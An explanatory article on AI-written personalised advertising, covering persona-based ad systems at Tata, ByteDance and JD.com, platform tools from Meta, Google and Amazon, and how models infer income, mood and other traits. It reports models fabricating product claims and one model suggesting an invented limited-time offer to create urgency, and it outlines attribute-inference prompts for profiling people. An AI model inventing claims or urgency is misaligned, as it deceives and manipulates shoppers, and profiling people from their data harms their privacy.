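# Personalised Advertising Generated by AI for Simulated Consumers, and the Risk of Manipulation

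## What is an advertisement written for a simulated consumer?

An advertisement written for a simulated consumer is one that a large language model, a program that generates text, writes to suit an invented person. Often the same model, told to react as that person would, then rates the advertisement before any real customer sees it. This appeals to advertisers because they can produce and compare many versions of a message without paying a copywriter for each one or a panel of shoppers to read them.

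*Agentic Multimodal AI for Hyper-Personalized B2B and B2C Advertising in Competitive Markets* (Sakhinana, Das and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, developed at Tata Research in India, that rewrites general advertising copy for different simulated consumers. The general copy for a laundry detergent might say that it removes stains and smells fresh. The version for the "Logical Strategist" emphasises evidence and scientific innovation, the one for the "Harmonious Connector" emphasises family and community, and the one for the "Organized Architect" says that the detergent is dependable and easy to use. For a college student who watches both prices and trends, the paper suggests that Tide could stress convenience and the trust that influencers bring, while its rival Gain could stress lasting freshness and its appeal on social media. Advertisements can be tailored this way without false statements,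 although nothing in the approach prevents them.

Each of those characters is a persona, a written profile of a real or invented consumer that lists traits such as age, interests and spending power. A simulated consumer is a language model instructed to react as the person described in a persona would.

### Targeting, tailoring and simulation

Discussions of personalised advertising tend to treat several activities as one. Targeting means choosing who sees an advertisement. Google's *Introduction to real-time bidding (RTB)* defines personalised ads this way, as ads that let advertisers reach users by their interests and demographics. Tailoring means changing the advertisement's content to fit the person or segment that sees it. A segment is a group of people whom an advertiser treats alike because they share traits. A detergent maker that buys space only on student websites but runs its national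 slogan there is targeting without tailoring. If it advertised to the whole country but changed the headline on rainy days, it would come close to tailoring without targeting.

The industry calls the most extreme form of tailoring hyper-personalisation. According to *Explaining hyper-personalization*, Rijo's (2026) guide for the trade publication PPC Land, the term has no standard definition, no regulator uses it as a defined category, and it spread through material from vendors and consultants. Its most useful meaning is tailoring ads to many small segments or to individuals, with a model writing the content.

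Simulation is also a separate matter, because it concerns how an advertiser writes and tests copy before anyone sees it. A firm could test several slogans on a thousand simulated shoppers and then print the most successful one on every bus in the country.

The distinctions matter when somebody says that personalisation "works". If sales rise after a company narrows its audience, the wording may have contributed nothing. Sakhinana and colleagues give a subtler example, with three imagined shampoos and three personas. The student on a budget gets an advertisement for the cheap brand ("Get more washes for less!"), the professional who likes luxury gets one for the brand with silk proteins, and the eco-conscious professional gets one for the plant-based brand. Because the product changes along with the words, even if real shoppers had preferred these advertisements to generic ones, it would be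 unclear whether they liked the writing or were shown a shampoo that suited them.

### What a persona is for

Marketers used personas long before chatbots. They would invent a character to represent a customer segment, give her habits and a personality, and write with her in mind. These characters could not answer back, as McGill Delve's *Marketers are pushing the boundaries of machine psychology* points out, but language models now let them. The Italian coffee company Lavazza fed consumer data to a chatbot and had it play "Adele", who represents French customers, and "Lucy", who represents British and American ones. Marketers can now also use personas as a test audience before launch.

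A simulated consumer can also imitate one particular person, which marketers call a digital twin. Columbia Business School built a dataset for this purpose by asking over 2,000 people more than 500 questions. Stefano Puntoni, a marketing professor at the Wharton School, told McGill Delve that such personas are "digital approximations". He argued that companies make most decisions without data because they lack time and money, so even an imperfect stand-in may be an improvement. That holds only if the stand-in's errors are not systematic. Yu Ma, a marketing professor at McGill, told the same publication that shoppers decide by mental shortcuts, while a model weighs more of the information it is given, which suggests that the errors might be systematic.

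A company last uses a persona when it is about to show someone an advertisement. It reduces that person's user profile, its record of the traits it knows or infers about them, to a type for which it has an advertisement ready. Amazon's Dynamic TV Creative, announced in May 2026, works roughly like this. According to Rijo, the advertiser supplies one basic video advertisement for the streaming service Prime Video. Amazon then estimates from a viewer's shopping, browsing and streaming how close the viewer is to buying, and changes the product image, headline, product details and call to action to match. The call to action, the part that asks the viewer to take a step, can read "Add to Cart" for one viewer and "Send to Phone" for another.

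A company can write and test an advertisement using an invented person, but it needs data about real people to fit the advertisement to whoever is watching. "Alice", a 30-year-old in the Tata work who is interested in fashion and travel, exists only as a list of traits. The advertisement written for her reaches a real customer only when a company decides that the customer resembles her. That decision normally involves profiling, which the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, in particular to analyse or predict such things as economic situation, health, interests and behaviour.

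### From auction to screen

Suppose someone opens a news site on a phone. While the page loads, software on the site gathers details about the device, the visit and the reader, often using cookies, small files that let a company recognise the same browser later. An advertising exchange, an automated marketplace, sends these details in a message called a bid request to platforms that buy advertising space for advertisers. Each platform decides whether to bid and how much. The exchange picks a winner, normally the highest bidder, and the winning advertisement appears on the page.

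The trade calls this real-time bidding. Google's exchange waits between 80 and 1,000 milliseconds for a response and discards anything later, according to PPC Land. The technical standard behind most of these auctions requires a bid request to contain only an identifier and a description of the space for sale. However, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, found that most requests also include the user's location, device type, language, various identifiers and the segments the user has been placed in. The ICO explains in its *Update report into adtech and real time bidding* (2019) that sellers and buyers find detailed requests more attractive because they bring in more revenue or allow more accurate targeting. The losing bidders also receive the data. Geoghegan (2025), in *What is Real Time Bidding?*, an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information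 Center, a US advocacy group, says that some companies join auctions only to collect it.

An advertiser's bid depends on the predicted chance that the reader will click. If the advertiser values a click at 50 cents and a model predicts a 2% chance, showing the advertisement once is worth 0.02 × 50 cents, or one cent. If better wording raises the chance to 3%, the same space is worth 1.5 cents.

Large platforms build this prediction into the auction. In 2002 Google began to rank search advertisements by the bid weighted by how often people clicked. Under such a rule, an advertiser who bids $1 per click and gets clicks from 2% of viewers scores 2 cents, and loses to a rival who bids 60 cents but gets clicks from 5%, for a score of 3 cents. Instagram combines the bid with an estimate of how likely the user is to take the step the advertiser wants, and with a score for the advertisement's quality,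 which falls if the text is sensational or solicits reactions. Advertisers therefore have a reason to tailor their copy even before the first sale, because they pay less for the same space when the platform expects people to act on the advertisement.

The usual measure of success is the click-through rate, the number of clicks divided by the number of times the advertisement appeared. Google's *Clickthrough rate (CTR)* gives the example of five clicks on 100 appearances, a rate of 5%. Rates are mostly low. A guide from PPC Land cites an average of 6.64% across Google Ads in 2026 and 0.68% for advertisements in ChatGPT. It also notes that misleading headlines and accidental taps raise the rate without earning any money.

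Sakhinana and colleagues report far higher rates than these, about 92.5% for their most closely tailored Tide advertisements and 66% for the untailored ones. The paper describes the number as clicks divided by appearances, but the consumers were simulated, so it is better to call it a clickability score, a model's rating of how likely a persona is to click. The 92.5% figure is not credible as a forecast of real clicks. The gap between the two versions might still be informative if simulated consumers rank advertisements in the same order as people do.

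### Before language models

Online advertising began by showing everyone the same message. In October 1994, AT&T paid the website HotWired roughly $30,000 to run a single banner for three months. Over the next decade, the main improvement was in targeting, as companies learned to track what people did online and choose advertisements accordingly. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) called this practice online behavioral advertising in a 2009 staff report. The FTC's definition includes the phrase "tailored to his or her interests", but such a system could do this by choosing among finished advertisements without changing them.

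Advertisers then began changing the advertisement itself, using templates. A designer left slots for the picture, the slogan and the price, and software filled them. In November 2009 Google bought Teracent, a company that sold this technology. Google said the technology could choose from thousands of elements in real time and adjust images, products, messages or colours by location, language or time of day, Search Engine Land reported. The Benton Institute's *Google Moves to Acquire Teracent* gives the example of a retailer's advertisement that could name the nearest branch.

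In the 2010s some advertisers became interested in personality. Psychologists had found that the pages a person "liked" on Facebook could predict their scores on a personality test, and Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, promised campaigns messages tailored to such scores. In March 2018 newspapers reported that the firm had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a quiz app, although most of them had never used the app. The firm closed within months. Nobody has shown that its messages changed many votes. The scandal's lasting effect was probably to make the public believe that a company might know a person's character and use it against them.

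The cost of writing advertisements limited all of these methods. The common personality test measures five traits, so an advertiser who wanted a version for every combination of high and low scores would need 32 advertisements, or 128 in four languages. Templates could only recombine what a designer had already made. Many marketers doubted that personalisation was worth the effort. According to Rijo, the research firm Gartner predicted in 2019 that 80% of marketers who had invested in personalisation would give it up by 2025 because of weak returns and the burden of managing customer data.

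Language models removed most of that cost. Writing 128 versions now takes an afternoon at most, and the hard part is knowing which to run. Testing each version on enough real people to compare how well they work would be slow and expensive. Simulated consumers are one proposed alternative.

### Hopes and worries

The most obvious hope is that people will see fewer advertisements for things they would never buy, and that sellers will waste less money. Amazon reports that advertisements with changing content earned 7.2% more per dollar spent, though the figure comes from its own internal data. Small firms could gain too, since a shop that could never afford an agency can now have copy in several languages. Simulation might also reduce the number of trials on people. Companies routinely run A/B tests, in which they show different versions of an advertisement to different groups of users and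 compare the results. Sakhinana and colleagues present their simulated consumers as a way to avoid the expense of such tests and the use of real customers' data.

Manipulation is the hardest of these worries to identify. A system that searches for wording that makes a certain kind of person click may find a good argument or a weakness to exploit, and we can't tell which from the click-through rate.

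Privacy concerns are easier to document. In a survey for the ICO, 63% of 2,300 people found it acceptable for advertisements to fund free online content, but the share fell to 36% after they heard how real-time bidding works.

Personalised advertising could also lead to unequal treatment, because the data used to tailor a slogan can also be used to tailor an offer. Companies already use personal data to change the products and prices that customers see. *How personal data is being used to control what customers see* (Aslam, Rose and Levitt, 2026) covers this practice in an interview with the head of an economic think tank. Customers who see only their own offers have no easy way to learn that others got better ones.

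## How does a system turn a persona into an advertisement?

The Tata system splits the job among several agents, each a language model with one narrow task and access to tools such as a search engine. Some agents study the market, one writes copy for a persona, others adjust the copy for rival products, and simulated consumers rate the result. Nearly all the agents are OpenAI's GPT-4o with different instructions.

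### Researching the market

The first stage produces a report on each product. A text agent searches Google, Bing and Yahoo for customers' opinions of the brand and the brand's own messaging, and also looks up ingredients and safety rules. An image agent collects pictures from Instagram and Pinterest and describes the logos, packaging and hazard symbols in them. A video agent analyses frames and transcripts from YouTube. Two more agents add financial results, survey data and search trends, and a coordinating agent merges everything into one document. Sakhinana and colleagues used data from more than 50 consumer goods companies and over 2,000 products.

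The system writes this report once and reuses it for every advertisement, which saves time and money but can also spread a mistake. If the text agent wrongly states that a detergent has a rival's plant-based formula, every persona's version may repeat the claim. A later check would not catch the error because it compares the advertisement's text with the same report.

### Copy, rivals and ratings

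The copywriting agent receives the market report and a persona's preferences, and writes an advertisement in the persona's language. Another agent turns the advertisement into posts for Twitter, Instagram and Facebook.

A separate part of the system handles products that compete for the same buyer. It gives each pairing of persona and product an affinity score based on how well the product suits the persona's interests, values and income. It also scores each product's advantages over its competitors. It then ranks the products for each persona and rewrites each advertisement to emphasise what sets the product apart.

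The stated aim is to avoid cannibalisation, where advertising one product takes sales from another. This mostly matters to a company that owns several brands or a shop that stocks them. Procter & Gamble makes both Tide and Gain, so it would have good reason to keep them from competing for the same student. Sakhinana and colleagues, however, treat them as products of different manufacturers.

Tailored wording is easiest to see when the product stays the same. In one of the synthetic experiments, a detergent called EcoClean costs $20 for everyone. The advertisement for a persona who likes luxury and cares about the environment calls it "The Luxury Choice for the Eco-Conscious". The one for a persona with an active life and a limited budget begins "Affordable EcoClean Detergent". Neither word is false, since there is no set price at which a detergent stops being affordable. But a shopper who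 saw both versions would learn little about whether $20 is a good price. Every version also compares EcoClean favourably with other detergents without citing a test.

The simulated consumers who rate the copy vary in occupation, income, language and emotional state. By income, 36% are middle class, 35.5% upper class and 28.5% lower class. Three quarters speak English, 12.5% speak Spanish, and the rest speak Asian, European, Middle Eastern or other languages. Their jobs range from office support and sales to healthcare and engineering. Each consumer's emotional state is positive, negative, neutral or complex. The upper class is almost as large as the middle class, which is unusual for a detergent's audience, and its ratings make up more than a third of any average over the whole population.

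The system uses four specialist raters for detailed feedback. They focus on facts, emotional effect, cultural fit and consumer preferences, and they check one another's assessments. Each rater scores an advertisement from 0 to 10 for clarity, emotional resonance, technical accuracy and cultural fit.

The formal goal is to maximise a weighted sum of five scores: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, faithfulness to the market report, and relevance to the consumer. GPT-4o and Nvidia's Nemotron supply the scores, and whoever runs the system sets the weights. Suppose one draft scores 9 for relevance and 5 for correctness, while another scores 6 for relevance and 9 for correctness. With equal weights, the more accurate draft wins by 15 to 14. If relevance counts double, the less accurate one wins by 23 to 21.

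In the synthetic experiments, GPT-4o rated the tailored versions 48% higher than the general copy for persuasiveness, but only 12% higher for clarity. A model also rated the clickability of Tide's copy. Fitting the copy to a persona raised that score to 83%, which was most of the total increase, and accounting for rival products added the rest.

### The advertisement for Alice

The persona of Alice, the invented 30-year-old, has eleven entries. She is a woman in Western Europe who speaks English, has a middle income and moderate spending power, and likes fashion and travel. Her financial behaviour is "value-driven", her emotional state is "excited" and her goal is to "explore". The system's task was to sell her Surf Excel, a laundry detergent.

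| Part of the advertisement | What it contains | Matching trait |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | "Hey Alice!" | Name |
| Picture | Trendy outfits with playful stains, and a stylish travel bag | Fashion, travel |
| Headline | "Adventure Awaits!", followed by a promise to keep the family's style spotless | Travel, excitement, wish to explore; fashion |
| Price argument | Quality "without breaking the bank" | Moderate spending power, value-driven |
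| Call to action | "Shop Now and Get Ready for Your Next Adventure!" | Travel, excitement, wish to explore |
| Setting | A family picnic in a park | None |
| Environmental appeal | "Eco-Friendly Cleaning", earthy tones, leaves and water droplets | None |

These matches are inferences from the wording. To show that a trait produced a phrase, someone would have to change only that trait and generate the advertisement again, repeating the test many times because a model's output varies from run to run.

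Two of the main themes have no basis in Alice's persona. The advertisement's title includes "the Magic of Family Moments", but the persona lists no partner or children. It also lists no interest in the environment, although Sakhinana and colleagues call her eco-conscious in their caption to the advertisement. The family theme may come from the market report, if Surf Excel's existing advertising features families. The green theme may reflect GPT-4o's associations with 30-year-old women in Western Europe. Either way, a real woman like Alice would receive an advertisement based on a guess, even if she could not have children.

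The advertisement also makes several unsupported claims about the product. It describes the detergent as eco-friendly, gentle on colours and good value, but gives no ingredients, test results or price. It mentions testimonials from families without quoting one. The claims become stronger as the system adapts the copy for other channels. "Families who trust Surf Excel" become "thousands of families" on Facebook, and doing one's part for the environment becomes "a positive impact on the planet" in the email. Some of these claims may be true, but a seller would need the ingredient list, a price comparison and the testimonials to show it.

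The model then reviewed the advertisement and gave it a clickability score of 85%. The review listed the use of Alice's name and the appeal to her excited mood as strengths, and it counted the eco-friendliness and the testimonials as benefits without checking either. Its suggested improvements included saying more about fashion and adding a limited-time offer, discount or free sample, because a specific incentive "could create urgency". If Surf Excel really had a sale that ended on Sunday, mentioning it would help Alice, but the model proposed the offer with no information about whether one existed.

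### A system in daily use

While the Tata system works offline on simulated consumers, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has deployed a related system for real consumers. It writes titles for search advertisements on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart. *HLLM-Creator* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2025) explains how the system works.

HLLM-Creator starts from the titles of up to 500 advertisements that a user has clicked on, rather than from a written persona. A small language model converts each title into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar items. A second model condenses the sequence into one embedding for the user. A third, larger model receives this embedding, along with the original title of an advertisement and the seller's list of selling points, and writes a new title. It can also use what the user has just searched for.

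The third model needed examples to learn from, but hardly any existed because advertisers tend to put all their selling points into one title for everybody. The researchers therefore had another language model, DeepSeek-R1, write personalised titles for 2.6 million cases from Douyin's click logs. For each case, it first described the user's long-term and short-term interests, needs and buying habits. It then chose selling points that matched parts of that description and combined the two in a title. The researchers told it not to mention the user's age or location.

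Splitting the work into two requests made a large difference. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 which of two titles a given user would prefer, and subtracted the share of losses from the share of wins. The two-request method had a net advantage of 43.6 percentage points over titles written without intermediate steps. Putting the same steps into a single request reduced that advantage to 13.6 points.

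Many of the titles contained fabrications. The researchers had a language model check each title for information that nobody could infer from the original title and selling points, and they discarded the titles that failed. Only about a quarter, roughly 650,000, passed. The researchers told the model to treat doubtful cases as fabrications, so the share discarded is not a direct measure of how many titles contained them. They also told it to ignore ordinary marketing phrases and descriptions that matched the user's profile, so "a must-have for office workers" could pass, but an invented money-back guarantee should fail.

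Training then adjusts the models to reduce the sum of four penalties, all with equal weight:

- The first concerns writing. At each point in an example title, the model assigns a probability to the correct next token, a word or piece of a word. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the title, so a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.7.
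- The second concerns clicks. From the user embedding and an advertisement's embedding, a small network predicts whether the user clicked. The penalty grows when it gives a low probability to a real click or a high one to an advertisement picked at random.
- The third compares each user embedding with embeddings of the written interest descriptions. It is small when a user's embedding is much closer to that user's own description than to other people's.
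- The fourth requires a model to reproduce the written description from the user embedding alone, and penalises it in the same way as the first. An embedding that has lost the user's interests does badly here.

The last three penalties force the user embedding to carry useful information. Adding them raised HLLM-Creator's net advantage from 30.8% to 42.6% over a model that received the search terms but no information about the user.

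ByteDance sorts its users into 256 clusters because it can't write a separate title for every user. With 100 million users and a million advertisements, that would take 100 trillion titles. The clusters come from a standard method called k-means, which assigns each user to the nearest of 256 centres, moves each centre to the average of its users, and repeats. The writing model then uses each centre as if it were an individual user. In effect, each centre is an unwritten persona, and the users in its cluster form a segment.

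This reduces the number of possible titles in the example to 256 million. The click-predicting network reduces it again by finding the clusters that best match each advertisement. For the best cluster, the system writes titles that include likely search terms, and for the best five it writes titles without search terms. Grouping users lowers the quality of the titles somewhat. In GPT-4.1's judgement, titles written for individual users had a net advantage of 5.4% over titles written for 256 clusters. But titles written for only eight clusters still had a net advantage of 68% over the advertisers' original titles.

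The system writes titles in advance because a language model is too slow to write them while a user waits for search results. It goes through every active campaign about once every five hours. A rule-based filter, which ByteDance calls the Badcase Killer, removes titles with fabricated content, sensitive terms or inappropriate numbers, places and brand names. The system adds the rest to a library of candidates. When a user searches, Douyin's software picks one title for each relevant campaign from all the candidates, so a personalised title appears only if the software picks it over the others.

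Fabrication remained a problem after training. In offline tests, 75% of HLLM-Creator's titles passed the fabrication check, compared with 60% for the same base model without the special training. When the researchers removed safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, the pass rate fell to between 9% and 53%. The 75% figure may overstate how well the system avoids fabrication, since the same check had selected the titles it learned from. The Badcase Killer presumably stops some of the titles that fail, but Chen and colleagues do not report how many get past it.

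In a live test on Douyin, the personalised titles raised the platform's "advertiser score" by 0.476%, though Chen and colleagues do not give a formula for that score. "Advertiser value", which they define as the price an advertiser bids for a conversion (a purchase or other desired action) multiplied by the number of conversions, rose by 0.297%. A version that uses the bid from Douyin's ranking system rose by 0.51%.

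The click-through rate rose by 1.789%. If that is a relative increase, as such figures usually are, an advertisement that got 1,000 clicks before would now get about 1,018. The comparison covers only cases in which a personalised title was selected, so the average effect across all advertisements must be smaller. The baseline was also strong, because the titles that the personalised ones replaced already included some written by AI to match the user's search.

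Tide's clickability score, by contrast, was 40% higher for the most closely tailored copy than for the general copy. Part of the gap may come from the weaker starting point, since the Tata researchers compared their best copy with an untailored advertisement. Still, a live system would probably not produce a gain close to 40%.

Some personalised titles on Douyin name the kind of person they are for, such as "professional women", and others change which facts come first. For users who care about quality of life, the model tends to pick selling points such as "health" and "smart" and drop "cost-effectiveness" and "large capacity". Such a title can be entirely true, but a user whom the system has classed as caring about quality may not learn from it that the product is also cheap.

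### Tailoring the picture

Pictures are harder to personalise because the product has to stay the same. If a system reshapes a kettle to suit a buyer's taste, the advertisement no longer shows the kettle being sold. *Design Your Ad* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents Uni-AdGen, a system that keeps the product unchanged and alters what surrounds it. The system comes from Sun Yat-sen University and the Chinese online retailer JD.com.

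Most earlier systems used separate models for the text and the picture, so neither output could depend on the other. Uni-AdGen produces both in one sequence. It represents a picture as tokens, each standing for a small visual pattern, and predicts them one after another as a language model predicts words. It generates the text first, then the picture based on it. To keep the product recognisable, the system takes a cut-out photograph of it and repeatedly feeds information about the product's shape into the model while generating the picture. The instructions allow the text to use only words from the seller's selling points.

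Personalisation relies on the user's past clicks, most of which are irrelevant. Somebody's taste in teapots, for example, may reveal little about which lipstick picture they would like. Uni-AdGen therefore draws ten past clicks at random, favouring products similar to the new one. If three past products had similarity scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their chances of being drawn first would be 60%, 30% and 10%. Less similar products stay in the draw because they sometimes reveal a relevant preference, such as a liking for pink backgrounds. The system then keeps the 40% of tokens that seem most relevant and instructs the model to follow their style.

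To train the system, Xu and colleagues collected about 19 million clicked images and texts from 1.1 million JD.com users. They tested it on 500 users by comparing each generated advertisement with one the user had clicked on. Including the click history helped the text much more than the picture. It raised a standard measure of overlapping wording from 0.225 to 0.435, but a measure of how similar the backgrounds were rose only from 0.617 to 0.634. Xu and colleagues write that even randomly chosen history improved every measure, but in their own results the background score fell to 0.606.

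A close resemblance to an old advertisement is also weak evidence that people will click on the new one. The user may have clicked on the old one because they needed a kettle, regardless of the background in the picture. In a separate test without personalisation, human judges found 92.6% of the pictures and 98.2% of the texts usable. About one picture in 14 had a distorted product, an implausible layout or some other fault, so a shop with thousands of products would still need somebody to check the pictures.

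### What the big platforms offer

Few advertisers will build such a system themselves. Rijo points out that Meta, Google and Amazon can run the whole process internally because they have the users' logged-in identities, the advertising space and the creative tools.

Meta's main product, which is already in use, makes several variations of an advertisement and shows each account holder the one they are most likely to respond to, according to Meta's developer page *Advantage+ Creative*. *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the advertiser supplies a goal, a budget, a country and material. Meta's software then decides who sees which version, where and at what price.

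Meta's *Get Started with Advantage+ Creative*, updated in February 2026, lists more than 20 features, most of which advertisers switch on separately. One generates different backgrounds for a product picture and delivers the version the audience is most likely to respond to. Another picks product details from the seller's catalogue according to what each viewer is likely to engage with. A third pairs the call to action with key phrases from the advertisement's source material. Others translate the text, or turn an English voiceover into Spanish in a voice similar to the original speaker's. Many features only crop, rearrange or select what the advertiser provided.

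An advertisement with AI-generated features must start paused. The advertiser is supposed to look at previews, then either activate the advertisement or make a new one without the features they dislike. The preview for a translated voiceover covers only the first six seconds, and the advertiser can't edit the result.

Meta's advertising tools also use personas. Swipe Insight's *Meta launches Advantage+ feature to tailor ad copy variations to personas* (2025) describes an option that infers personas from an advertiser's account and past advertisements, then writes headlines and main text for each. The advertiser can replace the generated text. The personas affect only the copy, not the targeting, so an advertisement written for a persona may not reach people like that persona. MediaNews4U (2025) reported that by December 2025 Meta was promoting a similar tool for images, and that nearly two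 million advertisers were using Meta's video generation tool.

Amazon's Dynamic TV Creative can choose whether a viewer sees the product's ratings, its price or the benefits of a Prime subscription. The 7.2% gain Amazon reports comes from August 2025 data on its whole ad-buying platform. Rijo notes that Amazon had not published results for the television product.

Google's advertising tools first selected from text that advertisers supplied, and later began generating text themselves. With responsive search ads, introduced in 2018, an advertiser supplies up to 15 headlines and four descriptions, and the software assembles a combination for each search. In late 2023 Google began offering tools that generate text and images for Performance Max, its automated campaign type.

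Many of the Meta features reported in 2026 were not yet fully available. In June the company was rolling out new text generation and testing tools, according to Hutchinson's *Meta launches advanced AI ad features* (2026). PPC Land reported that the text tool would also cover words inside pictures and use the advertiser's past results to suggest different messages. In July Meta planned to add its new image model, Muse Image, to Advantage+ "soon", according to MediaPost's *Meta Adding 'Reasoning' Image-Generator To Ad Suite* (2026).

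In October Meta presented an Ads Creative Studio in which marketers can make different versions of one video by changing its sound, length, captions or ending (MediaPost, *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools*, 2026). At the time of the event, Meta was still testing a way for companies to upload their strategy and brand voice guidelines. It also announced that its business assistant, a chatbot for advertisers, would be able to generate parts of an advertisement, update the targeting and change the budget. According to Hutchinson's *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026* (2026), the assistant will also remember what an advertiser tried in the previous quarter.

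## Where do the traits come from, and does simulation protect privacy?

The researchers made up Alice's eleven traits, but a company has to look up or guess each trait of a real customer. According to Sakhinana and colleagues, advertisers draw on their own records of visits and purchases, audience data from other firms, and the current context, such as the page, the device and what the person seems to be looking for.

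### From a shopping list to a headline

Interests are the easiest trait to infer, since a person who keeps clicking on tents probably likes camping. Spending power takes more guesswork. *πCreds* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a language model a list of someone's recent purchases and asks it to choose one of six household income brackets. The model must answer with only the bracket's number.

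Suppose the list contains store-brand pasta, a used textbook and a pack of bus tickets, and the model outputs "2", meaning $25,000 to $49,999. The advertiser's software records a limited budget in the shopper's profile and matches her to the budget persona from the EcoClean experiment. She sees "Affordable EcoClean Detergent", while a neighbour who bought silk pillowcases and a compost bin sees "The Luxury Choice for the Eco-Conscious". But she may be a well-paid engineer saving for a house. The software can't account for this possibility, because the output "2" doesn't include how uncertain the model was.

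A confidence score would help only if someone acted on it. *GraphProfiler* (2026) simulates an attacker and has the model rate its confidence in each income guess from 1 to 5, but the prompt requires a guess even when direct evidence is missing. In those cases, the model uses clues such as occupation, education, location and lifestyle.

Advertisers can estimate income from location because official statistics give a typical income for each area. *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) gives a median household income of $125,675 for one ZIP code in Chicago's Gold Coast, compared with $80,610 nationally. But about half the households in that ZIP code earn less than the median an advertiser would assign them. FTC staff studied firms that help sellers set individual prices and found more personal signals, ranging from precise location and browser history to mouse movements on a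 web page.

Companies can also buy traits from data brokers, which compile and sell records about people. The Markup's *Data brokers have detailed files on you. Here’s what’s in them* (2026), an investigation with Consumer Reports, describes files with thousands of details about finances, health and habits. In a companion article, *Who’s buying your personal data* (2026), consumers who asked a major broker for their files found entries on their weight, their drinking and how likely they were to get a mammogram. The mammogram entry is a prediction, so the files that companies buy contain the broker's guesses as well as facts.

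Data on mood is harder to buy because mood changes within hours. The best source is probably what people write. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, had a model classify 1.24 million messages that volunteers had sent to ChatGPT. About a third contained personal information. Of those, 12% revealed something about the writer's mental state, personality or mood, and 6% concerned wealth or salary. Only 1.5% disclosed an age. One person wrote that fear was "freezing" them. This describes a moment, and Zaman and Garimella note that such messages don't establish a diagnosis. A company that stored "anxious" in a user profile could still be using that label weeks later, when it may no longer be true.

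### What purchases reveal

Berke, Pentland and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories*, used purchase histories and survey answers from 4,248 American customers to measure how well shopping predicts personal traits. Their simple models took into account which categories of product a person had bought, but not how often.

The researchers scored each model by its AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random person with the trait above a random person without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The AUC was 0.91 for being female, 0.87 for being 55 or older, 0.73 for smoking and 0.61 for diabetes. Some clues were obvious, such as ashtrays, but less obvious ones also helped, such as pickles in predicting that a customer was white.

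The survey question partly explains the low score for diabetes, because it covered anyone in the household or sharing the account. Among people who lived alone and did not share their account, the score rose to 0.82. An advertiser may therefore infer a trait accurately from a shared account and still show the advertisement to the wrong person.

A strong clue can also leave a lot of doubt. Customers who bought a container for used needles had more than seven times the odds of diabetes in the household, other purchases being equal. About 12% of all customers reported diabetes in the household, which is odds of roughly 0.14 to 1. Multiplying by seven gives 0.97 to 1, or a probability of about 49%. An advertiser of sugar-free biscuits who relied on this clue alone would be wrong about half the time. The advertiser might accept that, since 49% is four times the average and a wasted advertisement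 costs little.

### What language models infer

In 2023 Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich showed that a general-purpose language model could infer traits without any special training. Their prompt gave the model one author's public Reddit comments and asked it to play a guessing game. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) contains an adapted version, which casts the model as an expert investigator, asks it to reason step by step and requests its three best guesses. In the 2023 study, GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. Human annotators had determined the correct answers by reading the comments, so the test covered traits that a careful reader could detect, and the model mainly reduced the cost of having somebody read everything.

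Later researchers compared the guesses with what people reported about themselves. Zaman and Garimella took the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed the messages a model had flagged as stating the writer's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. Then they asked Llama 3.3, a downloadable model from Meta, to infer country, gender and age from the rest.

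Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, profiled people from the advertisements they were shown, without using anything they had written. A browser plugin had recorded about 435,000 advertisements from the Facebook feeds of 891 Australian volunteers. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash described each advertisement, noted what each browsing session suggested about the viewer, and combined the notes into a profile.

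The table compares the models' accuracy with a simple baseline of giving everyone the most common answer in the sample. The baseline figures come from the makeup of each sample.

| Trait | Evidence | Model correct | Same answer for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | ChatGPT messages | 81% | 43% |
| Gender | ChatGPT messages | 76% | 66% |
| Age (4 brackets) | ChatGPT messages | 52% | 40% |
| Gender | Facebook advertisements | 75% | 64% |
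| Age (7 brackets) | Facebook advertisements | 41% | 21% |
| Employment (3 groups) | Facebook advertisements | 62% | 57% |
| Education (3 levels) | Facebook advertisements | 45% | 42% |
| Party preference (5 options) | Facebook advertisements | 40% | 37% |
| Income (12 brackets) | Facebook advertisements | 9% | 16% |

The advertisements revealed much about age and gender but little about education or politics. The model did worse at predicting exact income than someone who always guessed the same bracket. Chen, Tag and colleagues describe the result for party preference as dramatically better than their baselines, but one baseline always guessed the Liberal–National Coalition, which only 3% of the volunteers supported.

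Newer models infer gender more accurately, but not income. On a sample of 100 browsing sessions, GPT-5 identified gender correctly 76% of the time, compared with 60% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 74% for human judges. No model got more than 14% of the incomes right. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) also found that larger models generally infer traits more accurately than smaller ones from the same family. A company today could therefore probably infer traits more accurately than the results for Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash suggest.

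To choose between "affordable" and "luxury", an advertiser only needs to know whether someone's income is above or below some threshold, not the exact figure. The model's income guesses gave some information about this. They missed by 2.7 brackets on average, compared with 3.1 for a baseline that put everybody in one bracket. Search histories may reveal more about income. Among 212 Indian volunteers, Zaman and Garimella found that Google searches predicted income better than ChatGPT messages did, while the messages were better for age and education.

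The Facebook result also means that personalised advertising can reveal the profile behind it. A browser extension that blocks advertisements or finds coupons normally has permission to read the page, so its owner could collect the advertisements and infer the viewer's traits without access to Facebook's data. Tailored wording could make this easier because it can name the trait directly, as in a Douyin title that mentions "professional women".

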